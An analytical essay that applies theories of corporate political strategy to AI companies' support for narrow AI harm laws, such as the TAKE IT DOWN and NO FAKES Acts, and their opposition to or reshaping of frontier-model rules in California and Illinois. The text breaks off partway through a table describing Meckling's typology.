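# Why AI companies back some AI laws and fight others: what theories of corporate political strategy predict

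## The pattern to be explained

AI companies try to influence the laws that govern AI by writing to legislators, endorsing bills, hiring lobbyists, donating to campaigns and working through trade associations. Scholars of management and politics call this corporate political activity, a term for anything a company does to shape public policy. AI companies have recently had many bills to respond to. US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI.

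From 2024 to mid-2026, several of the largest AI and technology companies endorsed laws against specific harms, such as sexual deepfakes (AI-made images that pass for real pictures of a real person) and unauthorised copies of singers' voices. Over the same period, most of them opposed, or worked to soften, rules on the developers of the most capable AI models. Sympathetic observers would say the companies are supporting sensible laws and resisting bad ones, while cynics would say they are seeking goodwill by backing laws that burden them little. Economists, political scientists and management researchers have studied the same behaviour in other industries, and their theories offer further explanations.

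### Two kinds of law

A narrow harm law is a law against one specific harm or use of AI, such as sexual deepfakes, voice cloning or chatbots that are unsafe for children. A frontier-model rule puts duties on the developers of the most capable models because of what those models could do, regardless of how people use them. Journalists tend to call both "AI legislation", which the Institute for Law & AI thinks makes policy harder to follow. Its primer sorts laws by the harm they address and, separately, by who has to act, since a law against a single harm may still require many companies to act.

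In 2025, the U.S. Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a narrow harm law with two parts. The criminal part makes it an offence to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, under conditions that differ for adults and minors. It covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered by computer that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

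The Act also imposes duties on platforms. A website or app that serves the public and mainly hosts material from its users must set up a way for victims to report such images. Once it receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image was lawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. The criminal part applied at once, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to prepare (National Law Review, 2026). The enacted text gives victims no private right to sue, although the Institute for Law & AI says the Act does.

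A company that only makes a general-purpose image generator has no duties under these provisions. It would have duties if it ran a platform the Act covers, and it would commit a crime only if it published the images itself.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that develop very capable ("frontier") AI models, whether or not they also host what users post. A company that does both, as Google does with its Gemini models and YouTube, has duties under both laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter predecessor, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Since 1 January 2026, large developers of frontier models have had to publish transparency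 reports and a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also strengthens legal protection for employees who report safety violations and imposes civil penalties on developers that do not comply.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | SB 53 |
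|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Intimate images published without consent, authentic or AI-made | Catastrophic risk from the most capable models |
| Who has duties | People who publish the images; platforms for user-generated material | Large developers of frontier models |
| When a company has to act | When a victim sends a valid request | From the start, whether or not anyone has come to harm |
| What it has to do | Run a reporting process; remove the image within 48 hours; look for identical copies | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; share risk assessments; report critical incidents; respect whistleblower protections |
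| Enforcement | Criminal prosecution of publishers; FTC action against platforms | Civil penalties |

Most of SB 53 concerns disclosure, whereas a large platform has to meet the 48-hour deadline every time someone sends a request. SB 53 is therefore not obviously the heavier of these laws, and it is too simple to say that companies accept light rules and fight heavy ones.

### What a company can do about a bill

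Sponsoring a bill is the strongest commitment a company can make to it. In Congress, a sponsor is a member who introduces legislation, but in California a sponsor can also be an outside organisation that brings a proposal to a legislator and works for its passage. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups (Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project) and no AI companies as the source of the bill.

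A company can endorse a bill without sponsoring it. It may send a formal letter, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did on 28 August 2026. *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), its letter to Newsom about a child-safety bill, has the word "SUPPORT" in the subject line. A company may also give the bill's authors a quotation for their press release. Another position is "support if amended", which offers support in exchange for changes. This is a formal category in California, where an Assembly committee recorded it in 2026 for TechNet, a technology trade association, on a bill to update the state's rules for labelling AI-generated content. A company can stay neutral, sometimes because it has no view and sometimes because it has won enough changes to stop fighting. It can also oppose a bill in its own name, or leave that to a trade association so that its name does not appear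 on a letter against a popular bill.

Companies' statements do not always fit these categories. In May 2026, senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. The music service Spotify thanked them for improving the bill and backed a federal standard in principle, but added that there was "still work to do". The senators printed this statement under the heading "Endorsements", but rightly left Spotify off their list of endorsers.

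What a company says publicly about a bill may differ from what its lobbyists ask for in private. An endorsement is easy to give and easy to understand, and voters and reporters will remember that the company supported a bill against deepfakes. Lobbying is mostly about wording, which few people outside the process read. A company can sincerely support a bill's aim and still spend months trying to get a definition narrowed or a deadline moved. This is not sinister in itself, and YouTube, for example, wrote openly that it had worked closely with the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act before endorsing it. But a company may have helped make the bill it endorses tolerable, and the public can't tell from the endorsement alone how much the bill changed.

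Trade associations widen the gap between a company's public position and what it wants, because an association can object to a bill on behalf of members who say nothing or who later say the opposite. The public record is also incomplete. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on, but the company need not disclose which side it took. Letters to state legislators often become public only when a journalist obtains a copy. An endorsement is therefore decent evidence of what a company wants to be seen supporting, but weaker evidence of which laws it wants.

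### Who endorsed what

Google's YouTube was among the companies that backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, naming it in a blog post of 9 April 2025 as one of the legislative efforts it supported. The Senate had already passed the bill without dissent, and the House passed it on 28 April. The bill imposed real duties on YouTube, which hosts users' videos on a vast scale, but the work was familiar. YouTube already let people request the removal of synthetic content that imitated their face or voice, and it had nearly two decades of experience with Content ID, its system for protecting creators' material.

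The same post announced YouTube's support for the NO FAKES Act, which senators and representatives reintroduced that day. The bill would give every person a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The sponsors' announcement, *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar), listed OpenAI and IBM as endorsers alongside YouTube, the record labels and the actors' union. The trade publication Music Business Worldwide, in *NO FAKES Act aimed at cracking down on deepfakes reintroduced* (2025), also counted Amazon and Adobe as supporters, but their support is less certain because neither appears in the sponsors' lists of April 2025 or June 2026.

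A revised version followed on 20 May 2026. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, includes statements of support from YouTube, IBM, TikTok and OpenAI, whose chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described the company as "all in". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June. Senator Blackburn's announcement of the vote, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), has a long list of endorsers that does not include Meta, Microsoft or Anthropic. Their absence does not mean they opposed the bill, but it does mean that the industry did not back it as a bloc.

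A company's obligations under the NO FAKES Act would depend heavily on what the company does. Under the text that senators introduced in May, the U.S. Congress's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public can be liable. A platform such as YouTube or TikTok escapes liability if it removes the replica after receiving notice and then removes later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. These removals take work, but they limit the platform's exposure to lawsuits.

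The makers of AI tools get broader protection. A company is not liable merely because its product can produce replicas. It loses that protection only if the product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A general-purpose voice or image model meets none of these conditions. These terms come from the introduced text, which was the version under consideration when OpenAI gave its statement. The committee replaced that text in June, so the details may have changed.

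California's AB 3211, by contrast, would have put duties directly on companies like OpenAI. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it to help people tell AI-generated content from the real thing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which would have required generative AI providers to place imperceptible watermarks in their systems' output and make them as hard to remove as possible. The watermarks would have carried provenance data, a record of where the content came from. Large social media platforms would have had to label content for their users.

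OpenAI supported the bill anyway. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wicks that new technology and standards could help people understand the origin of what they see online, Reuters reported on 26 August (Tong 2024, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*). Microsoft and Adobe had sent letters of support too, according to a report two days later (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*).

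| Bill | Company | Date and form of support | What the law required, or would have required, of that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | YouTube | 9 April 2025, blog post | Take reports from victims; remove images within 48 hours; look for identical copies |
| NO FAKES Act | YouTube | 9 April 2025, blog post; 20 May 2026, statement | Remove replicas after notice; remove later uploads that match |
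| NO FAKES Act | TikTok | 20 May 2026, statement | The same as for YouTube |
| NO FAKES Act | OpenAI, IBM | April 2025, sponsors' list; 20 May 2026, statements | Little, as makers of general-purpose tools |
| AB 3211 | OpenAI | Letter, reported 26 August 2024 | Watermark the output of its own systems |
| AB 3211 | Microsoft, Adobe | Letters, reported 28 August 2024 | Watermark the output of their own generative tools |

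The AB 3211 letters came late. The Assembly had passed the bill 62 to 0, and legislators had produced its last version on 23 August, three days before the news of OpenAI's support. The industry had been much less supportive earlier in the year. In April, BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, objected to the breadth of content that needed a watermark and to a notification system it considered unworkable. TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), written on behalf of a coalition of trade groups, supported the bill's intent but opposed the bill, partly on the ground that some of its requirements were technically infeasible. Jackson thought the later amendments had eased the companies' concerns, which seems likely. Adobe had also contributed technical expertise to the drafting. It is harder to tell whether the amendments repaired a badly written bill or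 simply made it cheaper for the companies, and they may have done both.

Calling AB 3211 narrow is also open to dispute. It addressed only deceptive content, but it reached a large part of the industry. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, argued that it might affect AI companies even more than SB 1047 would. One clause would have barred websites from hosting AI systems that lacked a watermarking feature. On one reading, Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, would have had to remove most of its generative models. The final amendments may have changed some of this. If they did not, OpenAI was supporting a bill that would have hurt developers who give their models away far more than it would have hurt OpenAI, which was already attaching provenance data to DALL-E 3 images.

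The bill never became law, so none of the companies had to comply with it. The legislative record in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) shows that a senator had it moved to the inactive file on 31 August 2024, the last day of the session, and that it died without a vote of the full Senate. Wicks introduced another provenance bill in 2025, and TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025) urged legislators to vote no, arguing that industry groups were still developing their own standards. A year later, TechNet took a "support if amended" position on the bill to update the state's labelling rules.

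### The other half, and the candidate explanations

While OpenAI was supporting AB 3211, it was opposing SB 1047, a frontier-model bill in the same legislature. Kwon signed the letters on both bills. In his letter against SB 1047, he warned of a threat to California's position as a world leader in AI, according to ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024). News of his letter for AB 3211 came three days after that article. Google and Meta also criticised SB 1047, but AI companies and their leaders did not all agree on frontier-model rules. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called for SB 1047 to pass, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it. The pattern also changed in August and September 2026, when OpenAI went from opposing frontier-model rules to asking for them.

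The simplest explanation is cost incidence, the idea that companies back laws that others pay for and resist laws they pay for themselves. Management researchers distinguish a reactive strategy, in which a company responds to others' proposals, from a proactive one, in which it tries to shape a policy before its content is settled. Preemptive accommodation means conceding a mild measure to make a stricter one less likely. A company can also gain by raising its rivals' costs, which means supporting a rule that burdens them more than itself. According to theories of regulatory capture, an industry turns regulation to its own benefit, either while legislators are writing it or later, when officials enforce it. Companies might instead support narrow laws in exchange for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter (unrelated to preemptive accommodation, despite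 the name). The last explanation is sincere agreement. A company's managers may think that a law against sexual deepfakes is a good law, and would support it even if no stricter bill were likely and it didn't hurt any rivals.

Several of these explanations fit the same facts. YouTube supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, perhaps because it thought the law was right, or perhaps because it already had most of the systems needed to comply and knew that smaller platforms did not. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two theories predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't show which one is right.

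A better explanation has to account for which bills companies choose to back or fight, including the choices that are hard to explain. Self-interest easily explains OpenAI's support for the NO FAKES Act, which required very little of the company, but its support for AB 3211 is harder to explain that way because OpenAI would have had to do some of the work the bill required.

A theory also has to explain when companies announce their positions, as well as what they want. Microsoft and Adobe publicly backed AB 3211 in the last week of the session, months after their trade group had objected to it, and OpenAI changed its position on frontier-model rules in 2026 after resisting them for two years.

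Differences between companies are probably the hardest test for a theory. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, and SB 53 put the same duties on both. If only the cost of the law mattered, they should have been on the same side.

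## The simplest explanation: who pays for the law

Cost incidence is the simplest of these explanations because it assumes no long-term plan and no rival to hurt. Any cleverer theory has to explain something that this one can't, so the argument is worth setting out step by step:

1. A company takes positions on bills to protect its expected profits.
2. A law puts duties and liabilities on some companies and misses others, and a company can estimate its own share before the vote.
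3. A company that supports a popular bill gains goodwill, and a company that opposes it loses some.
4. So a company will support a popular bill that would cost it little, and will oppose a bill when the cost it hopes to avoid outweighs the goodwill it gives up.
5. Narrow harm laws cost AI developers little, while frontier-model rules cost them a lot.
6. So AI developers will support narrow harm laws and oppose frontier-model rules.

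The weakest step is the claim that narrow laws cost companies little and frontier rules cost them a lot, because that depends on the bill and the company. AB 3211 was fairly narrow, but it would have required OpenAI to watermark its output. The same reasoning would also predict that developers would support a bill about frontier models if it saved them money, and Illinois legislators considered such a bill in 2026.

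The timing of an endorsement also matters, because an endorsement can only cost a company money if it makes the law more likely to pass. YouTube endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act only after the Senate had passed the bill, when the company would probably have had to comply whether or not it endorsed it. The endorsement therefore cost YouTube almost nothing, even if compliance was expensive. A late endorsement of a popular bill is poor evidence that a company finds the law cheap to comply with.

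### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Who pays for a law shapes the fight over passing it. In the 1970s, the Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson developed a way to classify policies by whether the benefits go to a small group or to people in general, and which of the two bears the costs. He included it in a 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, lists the four types of politics that result.

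| Type | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Concentrated | Diffuse | Price supports for sugar growers |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Diffuse | Concentrated | Car safety laws of the 1960s |
| Interest-group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |
| Majoritarian politics | Diffuse | Diffuse | Defending the Earth against asteroids |

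Most of these examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on political analysis. The labels are easier to understand when one considers who has a reason to organise. A few sugar growers who gain a great deal from a subsidy will hire lobbyists, while the shoppers who each pay slightly more for sugar will hardly notice. According to Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), Wilson expected client politics to protect the industry from competition, and expected the industry to keep the arrangement out of public view.

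In entrepreneurial politics, a few companies bear the cost of a law that helps everyone a little. The public has no organisation to push for the law, so a politician or campaigner has to act as the entrepreneur and build support for it. Supporters of these bills usually attack an evil, and personify it if they can. Wilson thought they had little reason to compromise, because a softened bill would lose the moral appeal that won it support. Interest-group politics is more like a negotiation between two organised sides, who reach a settlement and then keep trying to reopen it. Wilson left majoritarian politics out of his 1974 study of business regulation because it involves little conflict of interest.

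The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits best under entrepreneurial politics. Its benefits are diffuse because anyone could become a victim of a sexual deepfake and the existing victims are scattered, while the platforms that have to remove the images are few and well organised. The criminal provisions also burden people who publish such images, but they aren't an organised group. The NO FAKES Act falls into a different category because record labels and the actors' union want the property right it would create. Wilson would have predicted bargaining between the organised interests on both sides, and the sponsors did revise the bill with help from companies such as YouTube.

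A frontier-model rule like SB 53 also looks entrepreneurial, since a few developers pay for a reduction in risk that benefits everyone. The grid therefore puts it in the same box as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although companies treated the two laws quite differently. The grid describes the fight over a law as a whole, so explaining why a particular company joins one side requires looking at that company's own costs.

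Even how to classify frontier rules is open to dispute. Developers may pass their costs on to customers, which would make the costs diffuse. DeLong relays a more basic objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This problem is acute for frontier rules because their main benefit would be preventing a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, it may be impossible to tell whether the rules prevented one or the developers paid for nothing.

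Gustavsson objects that the same policy can be classified differently depending on the baseline. Suppose Sweden debates cutting a tax rate on higher earners from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with the existing rate, the cut benefits a few people at everyone else's expense, but compared with having no income tax, even the lower rate takes from the few to benefit the many. AI laws raise this problem whenever one state copies another's law, because the second law looks expensive compared with no regulation but cheap compared with the law already in force.

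Politics can also determine who pays. For this reason, *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops Wilson's distinction between concentrated and diffuse costs and sorts policies by whether each side has organised. This matters for AI companies. The NO FAKES Act gives makers of general-purpose tools broad protection, and legislators amended AB 3211 before OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe endorsed it. If companies lobby until a bill costs them little and then endorse it, their support will coincide with low costs that they partly brought about. Who pays then explains the endorsement, but not why legislators agreed to the changes.

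### What a law costs a company

A new law costs a company whatever it must spend beyond what it already spends on the required work. The company also risks penalties and loses the freedom to stop doing that work. Suppose a platform spends $10 million a year removing abusive images, and a new law requires work that costs $11 million. The law costs the platform about $1 million a year. If the platform already did everything the law required, it would pay only for paperwork and any fines it received when it slipped up.

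A law that codifies existing practice is therefore nearly free to support. It might even be worth having, since the company gets public credit for work it was doing anyway. (A competitor that had done none of the work would pay the whole $11 million, and that difference may be an attraction of its own.)

The TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes no duties on the developer of a general-purpose image generator unless it also runs a platform, so the developer can support the Act at no compliance cost. Cost incidence therefore predicts support, or at least no opposition. YouTube is a better test because the Act does apply to it. YouTube's existing systems already did much of what the Act requires, so its extra costs probably come mostly from the 48-hour deadline, which means someone has to handle requests on weekends.

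OpenAI's support for California's SB 1119, the child-safety bill, is closer to pure codification. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI called memory and similar features integral to a safe experience for young people because they let ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. The letter also links to an announcement of teen protections in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI could support the bill's general approach without building a new kind of product. It also approved of the bill for treating AI differently from social media, which suggests it was comparing SB 1119 with laws it would have liked less.

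Illinois enacted a frontier-model law in 2026, and its costs fall quite differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill, SB 315, shortly before it became law. It applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its duties closely resemble those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it also requires an annual independent audit of each developer, which no other state did. The state attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the law, and private individuals have no right to sue under it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The audit and reporting duties begin in 2028.

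All of these costs fall on the developer, which can't avoid them by leaving someone else to host content. Their size depends on Gustavsson's baseline. A large developer already had to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents in California, so the Illinois versions of those duties add fairly little, but the audits are new. If the cost-incidence explanation is right, companies should accept the duties they already have and fight the audits. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, industry opposition had already led New York legislators to remove an audit requirement from the RAISE Act.

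### When a company simply agrees

Managers can sincerely support some safety laws and oppose others, so selective support doesn't by itself show self-interest or strategy. For example, a manager could believe that sexual deepfakes do proven harm to identifiable victims, that removing the images plainly helps, and that nobody yet knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or which rules would prevent one. That manager would support the TAKE IT DOWN Act and oppose SB 1047 without considering what either would cost.

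Sincere agreement with a law and concern over who bears its cost predict much the same pattern of company support. Historians of the welfare state have had a similar argument for decades about whether employers who backed social insurance were sincere. The two explanations also partly overlap inside a company, since people tend to find it easier to doubt a risk when the remedy would be expensive. DeLong quotes Wilson's view that a theory of regulation with one explanation is about as useful as "a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". Wilson also thought that ideas mattered alongside material interests.

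The explanations make different predictions when a company's beliefs and financial interests conflict. Supporting an expensive law against a proven harm is good evidence that a company's position is sincere, and so is turning down a benefit it thinks it shouldn't have. But a company that calls catastrophic risk too speculative to regulate should have little interest in protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. If it asks for that protection anyway, either it takes the risk more seriously than it admits or it fears lawsuits with little merit.

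### The Illinois liability shield

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois on 4 February 2026, would have given developers this kind of protection. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

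A developer would not have been liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would have escaped liability. Read literally, the bill would protect a careless developer whose model helped someone kill 100 people, but the victims' families could still sue if the model helped kill 99.

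The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework would also have counted, so a developer that obeyed SB 53 may have had almost nothing left to do.

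Lawyers criticized the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability and so has a side in this debate, but the bill's text supports the criticism. SB 3444 looked like a frontier-model rule but was more like an offer of immunity in exchange for some documents, because a developer that ignored it would have faced no fine and lost only the liability shield.

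In Wilson's terms, this is client politics. A few developers would have gained, and the future victims of AI catastrophes would have lost their right to compensation. Those victims can't organise because they don't yet know they will be victims. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about future victims of gun violence, and notes that the National Rifle Association works to shield gun manufacturers from liability for the use of their products.

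If AI companies judge laws by who pays for them, OpenAI should have supported SB 3444, a bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits, and it did. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported its support in April, following a story in Wired. OpenAI said that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology. That statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company considered catastrophic risk merely speculative. Because the bill was entirely about catastrophes, OpenAI's support also suggests that cost predicts a developer's position better than subject matter does.

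A month later OpenAI gave a different account. Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony for the company that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had said nothing about the safe harbor. The part about national standards is believable. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had written to Newsom about a similar idea in August 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), and SB 3444 would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it.

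The rest is harder to accept. The shield was the bill's main provision and the only reason a developer had to publish anything, and Transformer reported that the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". In any case, a company that wants one set of rules instead of several is still trying to reduce its costs. The change of position also fits cost incidence, because outrage over the bill had made supporting it more damaging to the company. Transformer also allowed that the change of mind could be sincere. The bill never got out of committee. Its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), ends on 22 May with its return to the Senate's Assignments Committee.

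Anthropic's position is hard to explain with the simple theory. The shield would have protected Anthropic on the same terms as OpenAI, but Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Munis that good transparency legislation should ensure public safety and accountability, and not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

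Cost incidence might still explain Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444. Munis's experts thought the bill unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up a small chance of protection and gained some good publicity during its ongoing feud with OpenAI. The protection may also have been worth less than it looked, since an Illinois statute would not normally settle claims under other states' laws, and a large catastrophe might well cross state lines. Anthropic may also have worried that a careless rival's accident would damage the whole industry. These explanations are plausible, but a theory that can add a new kind of cost whenever a company acts unexpectedly will never be wrong. If "cost" means the money and legal exposure that were foreseeable from the bill's text, cost incidence predicted that Anthropic would support SB 3444 or stay neutral.

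Anthropic's support for a rival bill is stronger evidence than its opposition to this one, because it was asking the state to impose duties on it. The rival bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official summary, *SB3261* (2026). Munis reports that developers would also have been liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The plan would have cost little for a company that already published one in California, but the liability would have been expensive.

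SB 3261 became SB 315, which required annual audits, and by May both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. The audits were what the industry had resisted in New York, and neither company could say that another state's law already required them. If cost alone determined their positions, both companies would have opposed the audits.

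## Reactive and proactive political strategy

Many companies wait before taking a position on a bill. If they judged bills only by their cost, they could take a position on the day a bill was introduced and change it only when the text changed. YouTube endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act after the Senate had passed it, and in Illinois OpenAI accepted the kind of audit that industry opposition had removed from New York's bill. Management researchers have been classifying how companies respond to government since at least 1980. Political scientists later added how likely a company thinks the government is to act anyway, a factor that cost incidence leaves out.

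### Waiting, complying and shaping

Federal regulation of American business grew greatly in the 1970s, and Weidenbaum (1980), in *Public Policy*, argued that companies therefore needed to become more involved in public affairs. He distinguished three responses to public policy. Passive reaction means waiting for the government to act and then complying. Positive anticipation means predicting what the government will do and planning the business around it, without trying to change it. Public policy shaping means trying to change what the government does. A company that lobbies against somebody else's bill is shaping policy in this sense, even if it starts late, so the scheme doesn't distinguish early lobbyists from late ones.

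Christine Oliver, an organisation theorist, sorted responses by how hard a company resists. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), she set out a scale with five steps:

- Acquiescence is going along with an outside demand.
- Compromise is meeting part of it, or bargaining over it.
- Avoidance is escaping the demand, or hiding the fact that one hasn't met it.
- Defiance is openly ignoring or fighting it.
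- Manipulation is trying to change the demand itself, or to win over the people who make it.

A company that drafts a bill and finds a senator to introduce it is manipulating in Oliver's sense, even if it does so openly and deceives no one. In Oliver's terms, TechNet's "support if amended" position on California's labelling bill was a compromise, and OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 was defiance.

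Hillman and Hitt (1999), in *Corporate political strategy formulation*, broke political strategy down into three decisions that managers have to make. The first is whether to take a transactional or a relational approach. A transactional company waits until an issue matters to it and then builds a strategy for that issue alone, while a relational company keeps up its contacts with officials from one issue to the next. The second decision is whether to act individually or collectively, usually through a trade association. The third is what to offer politicians. An information strategy gives them facts and arguments, through lobbying, testimony or commissioned research. A financial incentive strategy gives them money, mostly as campaign contributions. Constituency building puts pressure on them through voters, for instance by asking employees and customers to write to their representatives.

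Under this scheme, OpenAI acted individually and used an information strategy when it wrote to Newsom about SB 1119, and TechNet used the same strategy collectively when it sent alerts to legislators. The transactional approach is closest to what most people mean by reactive, because a company that waits for an issue to arise before it starts work will usually find that someone else has written the bill.

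Companies that start out lobbying reactively can become proactive. Drutman interviewed 60 corporate and trade association lobbyists in 2007 and 2008 for *The Business of America Is Lobbying*, and compiled the lobbying history of every company in the S&P 500 from 1981 to 2005. The number of lobbyists working for those companies, in-house or on contract, rose from 1,475 to 2,765 over that period. If companies lobbied only to fend off threats, they should have cut back once each fight was over, but in the four industries Drutman studied closely, lobbying held steady or kept growing.

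Drutman argues that companies learn to lobby proactively. A company first opens a Washington office in response to a threat. The lobbyists it hires then teach its managers that politics is worth the money, and the company soon looks for policies to promote. One lobbyist described the change as going from "leave us alone to let's work on this together". OpenAI's record fits this loosely. In 2024 it wrote letters about other people's bills, and by 2026 an Illinois senator was calling SB 3444 an initiative of OpenAI. But one bill is weak evidence of a trend. Drutman's account also describes change over many years, so it is little help in predicting which side a company will take next month.

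The words "proactive" and "reactive" are also hard to apply. Brown (2016), in *How do firms compete in the non-market?*, points out that lobbying can be either, depending on whether the lobbyist is raising a new issue or fighting an existing proposal. Someone who knows only how much a company spent on lobbying can't tell which kind it was.

### Four responses to a coming rule

In *Business as a Collaborative Partner*, Kim and Darnall (2016) examine which companies a government could usefully work with while drafting a mandatory rule. They sort companies into four types, based on whether a company is politically active on the issue and whether it supports addressing the underlying social problem. They illustrate these types with American companies' responses to climate regulation.

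| Type | Politically active | Supports addressing the problem | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Yes | No | Disputes the problem and lobbies against the rule | Murray Energy, a coal company |
| Reactive | No | No | Watches the debate and responds only once the rule exists | AirTran, a low-cost airline |
| Proactive | Yes | Yes | Presses for a mandatory rule, often because it has products ready for it | NRG Energy, a power company |
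| Anticipatory | No | Yes | Changes its own business but stays out of the debate | Waste Management, a rubbish collector |

Kim and Darnall use "reactive" more narrowly than usual, to describe companies that do nothing to influence a proposal. In the ordinary sense, a reactive strategy includes fighting a bill that someone else has put forward. OpenAI's campaign against SB 1047 was reactive in the ordinary sense, but it would fall under "defensive" in Kim and Darnall's table.

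Even the defensive category fits OpenAI poorly, because Kim and Darnall's defensive companies deny that there is much of a problem. The chemical company FMC, for example, told regulators that carbon dioxide was fundamental to life and therefore did society no harm. OpenAI did not make that kind of argument about AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company that agrees a danger is real but still fights the rule against it does not fit neatly into the table. The table does not separate caring about a problem from wanting a law about it, which is the distinction at issue for frontier-model rules.

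The proactive label also doesn't distinguish sincere agreement from self-interest. Kim and Darnall say proactive companies accept the evidence of a problem and see a chance to gain on competitors. Their best-known example is DuPont, which had already begun to explore substitutes for the chemicals destroying the ozone layer when it backed a worldwide freeze on them. DuPont may have believed the science, wanted the market, or both, and the label would fit in each case.

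### Adding pressure

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, offered a typology that predicts companies' behaviour as well as naming it. It combines a policy's distributional effect with perceived regulatory pressure. The distributional effect is the policy's positive or negative effect on the company's finances. Perceived regulatory pressure is how strongly the company believes the government will regulate, and it can be low or high. The combinations give four strategies.

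| Effect on the company | Perceived pressure | Strategy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
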